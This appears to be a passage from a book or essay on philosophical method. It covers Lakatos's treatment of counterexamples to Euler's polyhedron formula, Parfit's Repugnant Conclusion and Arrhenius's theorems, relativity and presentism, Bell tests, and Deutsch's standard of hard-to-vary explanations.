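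In place of new predictions, critics can ask whether a repair has any reason behind it except the refutation. "Knowledge is justified true belief, except in men with ten coins in their pockets" deals with Smith and explains nothing. By contrast, Dana Scott can't have added his clause to Gödel's definition of essence just to escape a contradiction, since he hadn't heard of one. (*Comparing the theories that survive* discusses a stricter version of this test, David Deutsch's demand that explanations be hard to vary.)

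### A cube with a hole inside

Mathematicians can't test a repaired theorem by experiment either, but they have found better and worse ways to respond to counterexamples. Lakatos (1963) studied these responses in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* through a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, with the real history in the footnotes.

The pupils are discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. They notice that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F always seems to be 2. For a cube it is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed this in the eighteenth century. The teacher gives a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

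- Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. This removes one face, so V − E + F should now be 1.
- Divide every face into triangles by drawing diagonals. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
- Take the triangles away one at a time, working in from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total stays the same until a single triangle is left.

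For a cube, the numbers are:

| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face cut out, the rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| A diagonal in each remaining face | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| One triangle left | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A pupil then describes a cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it. This solid has the corners, edges and faces of both cubes, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published this counterexample in 1812–13, after noticing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a friend's mineral collection.

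One pupil wants to abandon the conjecture. Lakatos was more interested in the people who tried to keep part of it.

*Monster-barring* means denying that the case is genuine. A pupil called Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. His classmates reply with two pyramids joined along an edge. These form one surface, but V − E + F is 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta changes his definition to exclude them, and has to change it again for the next case. Another pupil asks him sarcastically why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as a solid for which the formula holds. The mathematician Ludwig Schläfli came close to this when he rejected one star-shaped solid as not a genuine polyhedron because it didn't satisfy the formula.

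*Exception-barring* means restricting the claim. One version lists the exceptions, so that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels and so on. It is hard to know when such a list is complete. Lhuilier and his editor thought theirs was, but they had missed the joined pyramids, which another mathematician noticed twenty years later. A safer version covers only convex solids, meaning those without dents or holes, but this excludes too much. If you push one face of a cube inwards to a point, the dented cube has 9 corners, 16 edges and 9 faces, and 9 − 16 + 9 is still 2.

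*Lemma-incorporation* means finding the step of the proof that fails and making it a condition of the theorem. You can't cut one face out of the hollow cube and stretch all the rest flat, because the inner and outer surfaces don't meet. So the teacher restricts the formula to solids that can be stretched flat with one face removed, which include the dented cube.

A pupil refutes that too, with a small cube sitting on the middle of a larger one. This solid can be stretched flat, but V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The step about diagonals fails because the small cube leaves a ring-shaped face around its base, and a line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds the condition that any such line must divide a face in two.

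The class learned least from monster-barring, although it did make them define "polyhedron". The exception-barrers learned where the formula held but not why. The teacher went back to the proof and learned why the formula failed for each counterexample. His conditions also apply to solids nobody in the room had thought of, which is the closest thing in mathematics to a new prediction.

Even he needs some monster-barring. A pupil claims that a cylinder refutes the improved theorem, since it has no corners, two circular edges and three faces, and 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. A classmate gives a sensible answer, but one that uses Delta's old method: the cylinder is a joke, and no serious mathematician would call it a polyhedron.

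Lakatos also describes people who reinterpret an apparent counterexample. One spiky solid seems to have 12 star-shaped faces, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. A pupil insists that it has 60 triangular faces, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are correct, but the solid is a counterexample only on the first.

Philosophers can follow the teacher's method if they have an argument for the theory, since the argument gives them steps to examine. Russell's paradox was valuable partly because Frege had written out his proofs, so later logicians could see that he needed Basic Law V only to derive Hume's Principle. Most of the people who repaired the analysis of knowledge had no such argument, and their repairs looked more like a growing list of exceptions.

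### Parfit's mere addition paradox

Philosophers sometimes agree that a valid argument shows that its assumptions contradict one another, but still can't agree which one to drop. The best-known case, from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

Let a welfare of zero mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and let positive numbers mark lives worth living. Compare three populations:

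| | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1,000 at 100, and another 1,000 at 50 | 150,000 | 75 |
| B | 2,000 people at 80 | 160,000 | 80 |

Many people find all of the following plausible:

- *Addition.* A+ is at least as good as A. The extra people have lives well worth living, and their existence makes nobody else worse off.
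- *Levelling.* B is better than A+. It has more welfare in total and on average, and everybody has an equal share.
- *Transitivity.* If X is better than Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is better than Z.
- *Quality.* B is worse than A, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

By levelling, addition and transitivity, B is better than A. This contradicts quality.

Someone might give up quality at this point, since 80 is still a good life. But the reasoning can start again from B. Add another 2,000 people at 40, then level everybody at 64. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with four-fifths of the welfare that people had before it:

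| Rounds | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 80 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 1,048,576,000 | 1.15 |

By transitivity, a population of a billion people whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original population of a thousand people with excellent lives. Parfit called the general claim the Repugnant Conclusion. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living.

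Parfit's own paradox used a weaker form of addition, that A+ is *not worse* than A. This is enough to contradict quality. If A were better than B, it would also be better than A+, since B is better than A+. But the weaker form isn't enough for the repeated steps, because two outcomes may be so hard to compare that neither is better and they aren't equal either, and then "not worse" doesn't carry over from one round to the next.

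This gap gives a defender less room than it seems to. Add a million people at 1 to the original thousand, and then level everybody at 2. The total rises from 1,100,000 to 2,002,000, so if levelling still applies, a single round gives a result that isn't worse than A. The defender has to deny levelling in this case, where a thousand people lose almost everything so that each of a million can gain one unit. That is easier than denying that B is better than A+.

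Giving up any of the other assumptions also causes problems. Someone who judges populations by their average welfare will reject addition, because A+ has a lower average than A. But suppose we must choose between adding the 1,000 people at 50 and adding ten people in misery at −50. The first brings the average down to 75 and the second only to about 98.5, so the average view favours adding the miserable people. Arrhenius (2009), in *Population ethics*, calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, have argued against transitivity. They then have to explain how to choose among three options when each is worse than another.

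### Arrhenius's theorems

Parfit hoped somebody would find a theory that avoided all these results, and he called it Theory X. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has spent much of his career proving that no such theory exists.

Early proofs left an obvious way out. As Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, pointed out, they all relied on some version of the addition assumption, so a critic who rejected it escaped them all. A short proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* uses no addition at all. It treats welfare as a series of small steps and assumes two things:

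- For any number of people at one level, some larger number of people one step lower would be at least as good.
- If two populations are the same size, and everybody in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.

Suppose, for example, that multiplying the population by ten always makes up for a one-level drop in welfare. If we start with 1,000 people at level 100, then 10,000 people at level 99 are at least as good, and so are 100,000 people at level 98. After 98 steps we reach 10¹⁰¹ people at level 2. The same number of people at level 3 would be better, so 10¹⁰¹ people at level 3 are better than 1,000 people at level 100. This is the Repugnant Conclusion again, and anyone who rejects it must hold that at some point a tiny loss of welfare outweighs any number of extra people.

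*An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) proves that any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone and satisfies three modest conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the sadistic conclusion or an anti-egalitarian conclusion. The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that a population in which everyone is equally well off can be worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare. One of the three conditions is that a population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than anyone in the other.

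Arrhenius has also tried to block the reply that we should just accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *The very repugnant conclusion* (Arrhenius, Segerberg and Sliwinski 2003) considers a worse one, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which an enormous number of lives barely worth living, together with many lives of terrible suffering, can be better than a population of excellent lives. It proves that avoiding this conclusion conflicts with four other conditions. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) weakens the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion even further and still derives a contradiction.

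### What 29 philosophers and economists agreed on

For decades most people in the field treated the Repugnant Conclusion as Moore treated Hume's conclusion, as a reason to reject whatever implied it. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists publicly gave this up. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, make three claims:

- A theory may be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
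- It is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent that many plausible principles imply the Repugnant Conclusion.
- Other features of a theory matter too, and may decide the question.

They don't say that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and they disagree about why a theory shouldn't be rejected just for implying it. Some think that our reaction to it is unreliable. People can't picture billions of lives, they are bad at adding up many small amounts, and they may imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. This last suggestion keeps the theory and reinterprets the case, as the pupil did by recounting the faces of the spiky solid. Others read the impossibility theorems as an argument *for* the Repugnant Conclusion. Still others think that "a life worth living" isn't defined well enough to support a verdict, or that nobody will ever face such a choice. A population of 10¹⁰¹, for example,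 won't exist, because the observable universe has fewer atoms than that.

One of their arguments, made by Spears and Budolfson in *Repugnant conclusions*, is that the rival views don't escape this kind of repugnance either. Even the average view, which is meant to avoid it, leads to it if we count people who have already lived. Suppose that a million people have lived at a welfare level of −10, and that we can add either 1,000 people at 100 or ten million people at 1. The first choice raises the average to about −9.9 and the second raises it to 0, so the average view favours adding the ten million barely good lives.

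Agreement among 29 people doesn't make their claims true, and Arrhenius didn't sign. But their position doesn't depend on the number of signatories. Parfit himself eventually called it a mistake to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions are implausible. That goes too far as a general rule, since Moore was right to keep claiming that he knew his pencil existed. Parfit's point is more persuasive here, because people have offered explanations of why the Repugnant Conclusion would seem false even if it were true, and because every alternative also has implausible conclusions.

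### Does a shorter list count as progress?

A sceptic can point out that nobody has refuted any of Parfit's assumptions. The total view, the average view and the rejection of transitivity all still have defenders. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) discuss the worry that this disagreement leaves governments with no way to choose a climate policy, but argue that it may matter less in practice than it appears to.

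The theorems also allow each condition to remain plausible. If five conditions can't all be true, your confidence in them can't add up to more than 400%, but you could still be 80% sure of each one. Each time Arrhenius replaces a condition with a weaker one, he makes the conditions harder to doubt and the contradiction more troubling, but he doesn't show which condition is false.

Still, the theorems show that a philosopher can no longer consistently hold all the conditions at once, as many did. Parfit's search for Theory X cannot succeed if the theory must meet conditions like these. Popper measured progress by the distance between the old problem and the new one, and by that measure the theorems are real progress. Philosophers had been looking for a theory that satisfied all our judgements about populations, and now they have to find out which of a few specific judgements is mistaken and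 why nearly everybody makes it.

Some answers to the new question can be tested. If people reject the Repugnant Conclusion only because they can't grasp large numbers, they should make similar mistakes about large numbers in cases where the right answer is known. Psychologists could check whether they do, and whether people who make fewer such mistakes find the conclusion less repugnant.

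## Philosophical theories that conflict with tested science

In Bartley's check against scientific theory, a philosopher can use experiments that physicists did for quite different reasons. Michelson and Morley, for example, were trying to measure the earth's motion through the ether. Their failure to detect it helped Einstein's special theory of relativity win acceptance, and that theory causes problems for the view that only the present exists.

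### Untestable ideas in science

Popper came to think that scientists have nearly always worked under the influence of ideas they couldn't test. He called the large ones metaphysical research programmes because they shape scientists' sense of which problems are pressing and what would count as a solution. *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and its Problems* gives his list of ten, which begins with Parmenides' doctrine that the universe is a single unchanging block and includes the clockwork universe of Descartes and Boyle and the fields of Faraday and Maxwell.

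The standard example is atomism. Leucippus and Democritus held that only atoms and empty space exist. An atomist could explain any observation by saying that some arrangement of atoms had produced it. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far tiny grains in still water should wander if molecules are constantly knocking into them. A grain should typically get twice as far in four minutes as in one, and from the distances one can calculate how many molecules there are in a given amount of water. Jean Perrin measured the grains' movements a few years later, and his figure for the number of molecules agreed with figures that physicists had reached by quite different methods. The figures could have disagreed, so by then atomists were risking refutation.

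In the paper on Popper's metaphysics, Cláudia Ribeiro objects that the general doctrine of atomism never became testable. Perrin tested a specific theory about molecules. The claim that there is *nothing but* atoms and empty space is as hard to test as ever, and a stubborn atomist could still say that fields consist of smaller atoms. This seems right, but critics can still challenge a general doctrine when it conflicts with the specific theories that scientists do test.

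Watkins clarified the logic of such conflicts in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), where he described what he called haunted-universe doctrines. A night of strange noises seems to confirm that a house is haunted, but a quiet night doesn't refute it, because ghosts are often supposed to be invisible. Similarly, each cause we find seems to confirm the determinist doctrine "Every event has a cause", but failing to find a cause doesn't refute it. Such doctrines have the form "for every this, there is some that", with no directions for finding the "that".

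Watkins's neatest example is "Every substance has a solvent." If a chemist tries a thousand liquids on gold without success, the solvent may be the next one. But the doctrine contradicts "Gold is insoluble", which is easy to refute, since one successful liquid would do it. Suppose that chemists had tried hard to dissolve gold and had always failed. They would have had good reason to accept that gold is insoluble, and so to reject the doctrine, just as tests of energy conservation count against a perpetual motion machine. (In fact a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid dissolves gold.)

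Hempel (1958) replied that Watkins had not shown that these doctrines form a separate class of factual but non-empirical statements. But the critic needs only the logical point that an untestable statement can contradict a testable one.

Watkins (1958), in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics*, applied the idea to determinism and the conservation of energy, among other doctrines. A conservation law that lists every form of energy is testable. Without the list, it amounts to "For every loss of energy there is a matching gain somewhere", which nobody can refute. Around 1930, energy seemed to go missing in one kind of radioactive decay. Bohr was ready to give up conservation in such cases, but Pauli guessed that an unknown particle was carrying the energy off, and physicists detected the neutrino 26 years later. Pauli's belief in conservation led him to a good guess, but he could have kept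 that belief even if no particle had been found.

### The present in Andromeda

Presentism is the view that only the present exists. Dinosaurs did exist and next year's Olympic champions will, but on this view neither are part of reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) contrasts presentism with eternalism, the view that past, present and future things are equally real, and with an intermediate view that the past and present are real but the future isn't. Presentism is probably the closest of the three to common sense. No observation could contradict it by itself, because every observation is made in the present.

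Presentism requires a single present, shared by everyone, that contains everything happening across the universe. Newton's physics has such a present, but special relativity doesn't, because light has the same speed for everyone in steady motion. Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving railway carriage. For a passenger, the light travels the same distance in each direction, so it hits the front and back walls at the same time. For someone on the platform, the back wall is moving towards the light and the front wall away from it, so the light hits the back wall first. The theory gives no reason to say that either of them is wrong.

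The size of the disagreement is roughly vL/c², where v is the relative speed, L the distance between the events and c the speed of light. Across a room it is far too small to notice, but over a great distance it adds up. Suppose that our commuter is sitting at her bus stop when a man walks past at 1.5 metres per second, straight towards the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. His speed is five billionths of the speed of light. Five billionths of 2.5 million years is 0.0125 years, or about four and a half days. So an event in Andromeda that is four and a half days in the future by her reckoning is happening now by his. (This ignores gravity and the expansion of the universe.)

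They can't settle this by looking, because the light from whatever is happening there will take 2.5 million years to arrive.

### Putnam's argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this into an argument against presentism in *Time and Physical Geometry* (Putnam 1967). He imagined two people passing at a large fraction of the speed of light, but a walker will do if the distance is great enough. Let there be a space battle in Andromeda that is happening now by the walker's reckoning:

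1. Everything that exists now is real. (Half of presentism.)
2. The walker exists now, since he is passing the commuter. So he is real.
3. There are no privileged observers. If everything simultaneous with the commuter, by her reckoning, is real, then everything simultaneous with the walker, by his, is real too.
4. So the battle is real.

But for the commuter the battle is still days in the future. That contradicts the other half of presentism, that only things that exist now are real. Putnam extended the argument to every past and future event by adding observers at other places, moving in other directions.

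Putnam used the same case against Aristotle, who thought that if nothing has yet determined who will win tomorrow's sea battle, it is neither true nor false that a given side will win. If a battle is over for the walker but still to come for the commuter, then on Aristotle's view the walker must say that there is a truth about who won, and the commuter must say that there isn't one yet. Putnam concluded that the problem of whether the future is real was "solved by physics and not by philosophy".

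The universe he was left with looks a lot like Parmenides' block. Einstein believed in something similar, and Popper called him "Parmenides" when they argued about it in 1950.

### Stein's reply

The philosopher Howard Stein answered Putnam in 1968 and restated his objection in *On Relativity Theory and Openness of the Future* (1991), after others had repeated Putnam's argument. Stein objected that Putnam assumes the commuter's "now" extends to Andromeda. Special relativity gives no objective meaning to a distant present, so the argument assumes something the theory denies.

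Stein proposed asking instead what is already settled as of a particular place and moment. He answered that the settled events are those that could have influenced what happens there through a signal no faster than light. Physicists call the region containing these events the past light cone. For the commuter at her bus stop, it contains nothing in Andromeda more recent than 2.5 million years ago, so the battle isn't settled as of her position. The walker is at the same place and moment as he passes her, so it isn't settled for him either.

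He also proved that no other answer is possible. The proof assumes that whatever is settled as of a settled event is itself settled, that some things are still open, and that only the geometry of space and time decides which are which. Suppose that, as of the commuter's bus stop today, some event in Andromeda is settled although no signal from it could have reached her. The geometry doesn't distinguish this pair of events from any other pair that no signal could connect, so in every such pair each event must be settled as of the other. No signal could connect the Andromeda event with the commuter's breakfast tomorrow, so her breakfast is settled as of the Andromeda event. Since the Andromeda event is settled as of today, her breakfast is too. The same reasoning applies to every other event, so nothing is open, which contradicts the second assumption.

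This preserves the open future but does little for presentism. A presentist who accepts Stein's picture has to shrink the present to almost nothing. Hinchliff, himself a presentist, examined models for fitting his view to relativity, and one of them reduces the present to a point. Putnam had already found a strange consequence of tying truth to light cones. The commuter's successors will one day be able to say truly that the battle happened, though no one on earth could ever truly have said that it was happening.

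Putnam later changed his mind about much of this, agreeing with several critics in *Reply to Mauro Dorato* that whether the past and future are "real" is a pseudo-question. A presentist who says dinosaurs don't exist means that none exist now, and an eternalist who says they do means that some exist at some time or other, so the two may not be disagreeing. Putnam still thought it incoherent to say that there are definite truths about the past and present but not about the future. He also still rejected Stein's reply, because "real" was supposed to mean real independently of any observer.

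That last complaint is only partly fair. What is settled in Stein's sense depends on a place and a time, but not on who is there or how they are moving. We already accept that what counts as past depends on when we ask.

### A frame that nobody can detect

A presentist can also deny step 3. Perhaps one state of motion is special, and events are really simultaneous only if they are simultaneous according to someone in that state. The commuter and the walker would then probably both be wrong, and neither could ever find out.

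Lorentz's suggestion that moving objects shrink grew into a physical theory that fits this idea. In it, moving clocks also slow down, and the two effects together make motion relative to the special frame undetectable. The theory's predictions match Einstein's, so no experiment can favour one over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on presentism reports two objections. Craig Callender objects that the special frame is extra structure that nobody can observe, which violates Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more than we need. Yuri Balashov and Michel Janssen object that the theory leaves a coincidence unexplained. Einstein traced the shrinking and slowing to the geometry of space and time, which affects everything alike, but for a follower of Lorentz, the separate laws for each kind of matter just happen to produce the same effects.

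Neither objection refutes the special frame. A presentist who is surer of the single present than of anything in physics could reverse the argument, as Moore did with his pencil. But this reversal is weaker when we can explain why people would hold the belief even if it were false, as we can here. If one person walks past another in a room, they disagree about the timing of events ten metres apart by less than a thousandth of a trillionth of a second. That is too little to notice, so people would believe in a shared present whether or not there was one.

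### Bell's bound

Einstein also had firm views about quantum theory, the physics of atoms and light. He thought that particles have definite properties before anyone measures them, and that nothing we do here can instantly change what is real somewhere else. In 1964 the Northern Irish physicist John Bell showed that, although each view looks like pure metaphysics, together they have measurable consequences.

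The simplest version comes from a paper that John Clauser and three others published in 1969. A source sends out pairs of particles, one to Alice and one to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses between two measurements, and so does Bob, and every result is either +1 or −1. Suppose that each pair carries ready-made answers to all four measurements. Call Alice's a and a′, and Bob's b and b′. Suppose too that Alice's choice can't affect Bob's answer, or his hers. Now consider this quantity:

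> S = ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

Bob's two answers are either the same or opposite, so one of the brackets is always zero:

| b | b′ | b + b′ | b − b′ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 2a |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2a′ |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −2a′ |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2a |

Since a and a′ are +1 or −1, S is 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average can't be more than 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products on each pair. But if they choose their measurements independently of what the pairs carry, they can find the average of each product over many pairs and add them up.

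Quantum theory predicts that for suitable pairs and measurements, the first three products average about 0.71 and the last about −0.71. Adding the first three averages and subtracting the last gives S of about 2.83, which no list of predetermined answers can produce.

Suppose instead that the answers aren't ready-made, and each particle has only a tendency to give +1 or −1, fixed by its own past and by the measurement made on it. Then a, a′, b and b′ become averages between −1 and +1, and the sum still can't exceed 2. So denying that the answers exist in advance isn't enough to keep local causes, in the sense that any correlation between distant events comes from something in their shared past.

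### The Delft experiment

Experimenters had been finding values above 2 since the 1970s, but their experiments had loopholes. In some, the detectors missed most of the particles, and the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. In others, a signal from one side could have reached the other in time to affect the result.

In 2015 Bas Hensen, Ronald Hanson and colleagues at Delft closed both gaps in one experiment. They used electrons trapped in two diamonds, in laboratories 1.3 kilometres apart. Each laboratory chose its measurement at random and recorded the result within the roughly 4.3 microseconds that light takes to travel between them. To link the electrons, each diamond sent a particle of light to a third station between the laboratories, where a detector signalled when the link had succeeded. This happened about once an hour, but the electrons always gave a result after each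 success, so there were no missing cases.

In 220 hours the team collected 245 trials and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20. If the world obeyed Bell's assumptions, the chance of a result at least this extreme would be at most 3.9%. That is fairly weak evidence by the standards of physics, but later the same year groups in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, reached the same conclusion using light, with far smaller chances of a fluke.

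The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who was one of Clauser's co-authors, called this kind of work experimental metaphysics. The experiments don't tell us which of the assumptions is false, though, and each one has people willing to deny it:

- Followers of David Bohm, whose theory comes up below, deny that causes are local.
- Some physicists deny that Alice and Bob's choices are independent of what the particles carry. Something in the past might have fixed both. In 2018 a team in Vienna let light from distant quasars choose the measurements, so any common cause of that kind would have to be at least 7.8 billion years old.
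- Others allow causes to work backwards in time, so that Alice's choice affects the pair when it sets out.
- Believers in many worlds deny that a measurement has just one result. On their view every possible result occurs, in different branches of reality.

Nobody has shown that any of these is impossible. The second is perhaps the hardest to believe, because if we could explain away a correlation by saying that past events had combined in a way that misled the experimenters, we could not trust any controlled trial.

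The experiments may also bear on the argument about time. Dorato asks in *On Becoming, Relativity, and Nonseparability* whether correlations like these make distant results definite relative to one another, even though no signal could connect them. If they do, Stein's account of what is already settled needs revising.

### Determinism after quantum theory

People often say that quantum theory refuted determinism. The textbook version of the theory describes a particle with a spread-out wave that gives only the probabilities of finding it in different places. When someone measures the particle's position, the wave collapses at random to one result.

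In 1952 Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics in which nothing is random. Every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion by an exact law, so the wave and the positions at the start fix everything that follows. Outcomes appear random because we don't know the starting positions. If these are distributed as the wave prescribes, Bohm's theory and textbook quantum mechanics make the same predictions for all the standard experiments.

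Determinists used to respond to a failed prediction by saying that we hadn't found the right description of the present. Bohm specified what that description would contain, but his theory also implies that nobody could ever know enough of it to predict outcomes better than quantum probabilities allow. So Popper was right about determinism in one respect, since nobody has refuted it and nobody can with standard experiments.

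Bohm's theory escapes Bell's bound because the motion of Bob's particle can depend instantly on what Alice does, however far away she is. This requires a fact about which distant events are simultaneous, so the usual versions of the theory need a special frame of reference. Presentists wanted to add the same kind of frame. Some have welcomed the overlap, and the frame does look less like an ad hoc repair if both theories use it. But both theories then depend on something that no experiment can reveal.

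Some indeterministic theories are more testable. In 1986 the physicists Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that collapses happen spontaneously, without observation. Each particle would collapse about once in 300 million years. A visible pointer contains about 10²³ particles, so about ten million of them would collapse every second, and because the particles are bound together, these collapses would keep the pointer in one place. Unlike the textbook version, this theory makes slightly different predictions from ordinary quantum theory. Large enough objects should not behave like waves, and the collapses should jostle charged particles and make them give off faint radiation.

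Physicists have looked for the radiation in laboratories deep underground, where there is little other radiation to confuse it with. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues found none with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Their result ruled out the simplest version of a theory by Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, in which gravity causes the collapse. In 2025 the XENONnT collaboration, using a dark matter detector in the same laboratory, excluded the original parameter values for the best-known successor to the 1986 theory. Defenders can still choose other values, or change the details so that the collapses produce less radiation, but each exclusion leaves them fewer options.

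None of this settles whether determinism is true. An indeterminist could return to textbook quantum mechanics if every spontaneous-collapse theory failed, and if one passed, a determinist could say that each collapse has a hidden cause.

### What happens when the science changes

Physics can rule out a combination of philosophical and physical claims even when it can't rule out any one of them alone. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, except that no experiment could ever test some of these assumptions separately. Even so, anyone who accepts the Delft result can't also believe in determinism, local causes, single results and freely chosen measurements all at once. Many people before 1964 would have seen nothing wrong with believing all four.

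The constraint is also only as reliable as the physics behind it. Kant thought that Newton's theory committed him to determinism about the observable world, and Newton's theory turned out to be false. Special relativity is incomplete, since it leaves out gravity. General relativity includes gravity, and in it a universe where matter is spread evenly has a natural cosmic time, which cosmologists use when they say the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Presentists can claim that this gives them their single present without an undetectable frame. But Gödel discovered in 1949 that Einstein's equations also allow a rotating universe with no cosmic time. He thought it unsatisfactory that whether time really passes should depend on how matter happens to be arranged.

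Bell's argument is less vulnerable to this kind of change. The bound of 2 comes from arithmetic and a few assumptions, and the measured value of 2.42 comes from counting results in Delft. Neither depends on quantum theory being true, so supporters of any theory that replaces it will also have to give up one of those assumptions.

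## Comparing the theories that survive

A presentist who believes in an undetectable special frame of reference and an eternalist who doesn't can agree about the result of every experiment without either contradicting himself. In population ethics, the total view and the average view have both survived decades of counterexamples. At most one theory in each pair is true, so a critic who has run out of refutations needs another way to choose between them.

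The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing and takes much of his theory of knowledge from Popper, thinks the same standard works for both science and philosophy. He wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing their details would ruin them as explanations.

### Persephone and the tilted earth

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) compares two explanations of winter. In the Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone. Her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, negotiates her release, but the terms include a magic seed that compels Persephone to return to Hades once a year. While she is away, Demeter grieves and makes the world cold.

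The Persephone myth is falsifiable. It implies that winter comes everywhere at once, because Demeter's grief cools the whole world, and a Greek who sailed far enough south could have discovered that it doesn't. But the myth's details can easily be changed without affecting what it explains. A curse could force Persephone back to the underworld as well as the seed does. Deutsch invents a version in which she escapes and takes revenge every spring by cooling the caverns of the underworld, which drives their hot air up to us and causes summer. This version fits the same facts, although it reverses much of the story. A Greek who heard about Australian summers could have added that Demeter banishes warmth only from her own neighbourhood, which sends it south. Refuting one version of such a story brings nobody closer to the truth, because another can always replace it.

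The modern explanation of the seasons is that the earth's axis leans at an angle to its path around the sun. For half the year the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun, whose rays then fall more steeply there and warm each square metre more. Every part of this helps explain the seasons. The moon can't replace the sun, for example, because the moon's position in the sky doesn't repeat once a year and its light doesn't heat us. Anyone with a lamp can check that a surface facing it warms faster than a slanted one. If both hemispheres had winter at the same time, no small change would have saved the explanation.

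Suppose an ancient astronomer who knew only the Mediterranean thought that the tilt of the earth's axis causes the seasons, but disliked the implication that they are reversed in the south. He could have said that the tilt causes the seasons in the known world, and that everywhere else the seasons come at the same time of year. That would fit everything he had seen. But if the tilt doesn't reverse the seasons in the south, it can't cause them at home either, so his amended theory no longer explains the seasons anywhere.

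A critic can apply this standard to a theory before anyone has refuted it, which makes it stricter than a ban on ad hoc repairs. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch considers the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. The theory is easy to test but not worth testing, because it doesn't explain how the grass would work. The standard also helps with the Duhem–Quine problem. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), Deutsch notes that logic always leaves countless options for which theory to reject, but that few good explanations are ever available. When physicists seemed to have measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, they could have rejected relativity, but the only good explanation anyone found was a badly attached optical cable.

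### Explanations that depend on their rivals

Deutsch told the radio station KERA (2011) that the same test applies to art, morality and political philosophy. His most developed philosophical case, which begins with Galileo, is an argument against solipsism, the view that only one mind exists and everything else is its dream.

The Inquisition was willing to let Galileo calculate with the sun-centred theory as long as he agreed that the earth really stood still. Deutsch explains that the planets would then have to follow complicated paths around a stationary earth, chosen so that no observation from the earth could tell this theory apart from the sun-centred one. But if you ask a supporter of this theory why Mars sometimes turns back on its path, he can only answer that this is how it would look if the earth were moving, so explaining anything with his theory requires first understanding the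 one he rejects.

Deutsch finds the same fault in solipsism, and introduces it with a joke. A professor lectures in defence of solipsism, and afterwards several students tell him that they agreed with every word. They can't have agreed, because a student who believes that she is the only mind disagrees with the professor, who believes that he is the only one.

The professor can reply that the students are dream-people and that he was only clarifying his own ideas. But these dream-people surprise him and hold opinions he rejects, and he has to do dreamed experiments to discover the laws that his dreamed planets obey. So he must divide "himself" into a small part that he is aware of and a vast part that behaves just like a physical world. His theory then contains everything the realist believes in, under another name, plus a process he can't explain that makes the small part feel that the rest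 is outside it.

Popper's criticism of idealism removed Hume's reasons for it. Deutsch's criticism also works against someone who claims, without giving reasons, that the world is his dream, at least when he tries to explain something with that theory. Deutsch accepts that such a claim may be true even if nobody can defend it, but he denies that an explanation nobody can defend is an explanation.

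He also rejects the common idea that mathematical arguments are more reliable than scientific ones, and scientific arguments more reliable than philosophical ones. He thinks the argument against solipsism is far more compelling than any argument in science, because every scientific argument assumes that solipsism is false. But this shows only that the falsity of solipsism is at least as certain as the conclusions of science. A particular argument against solipsism could still be weak.

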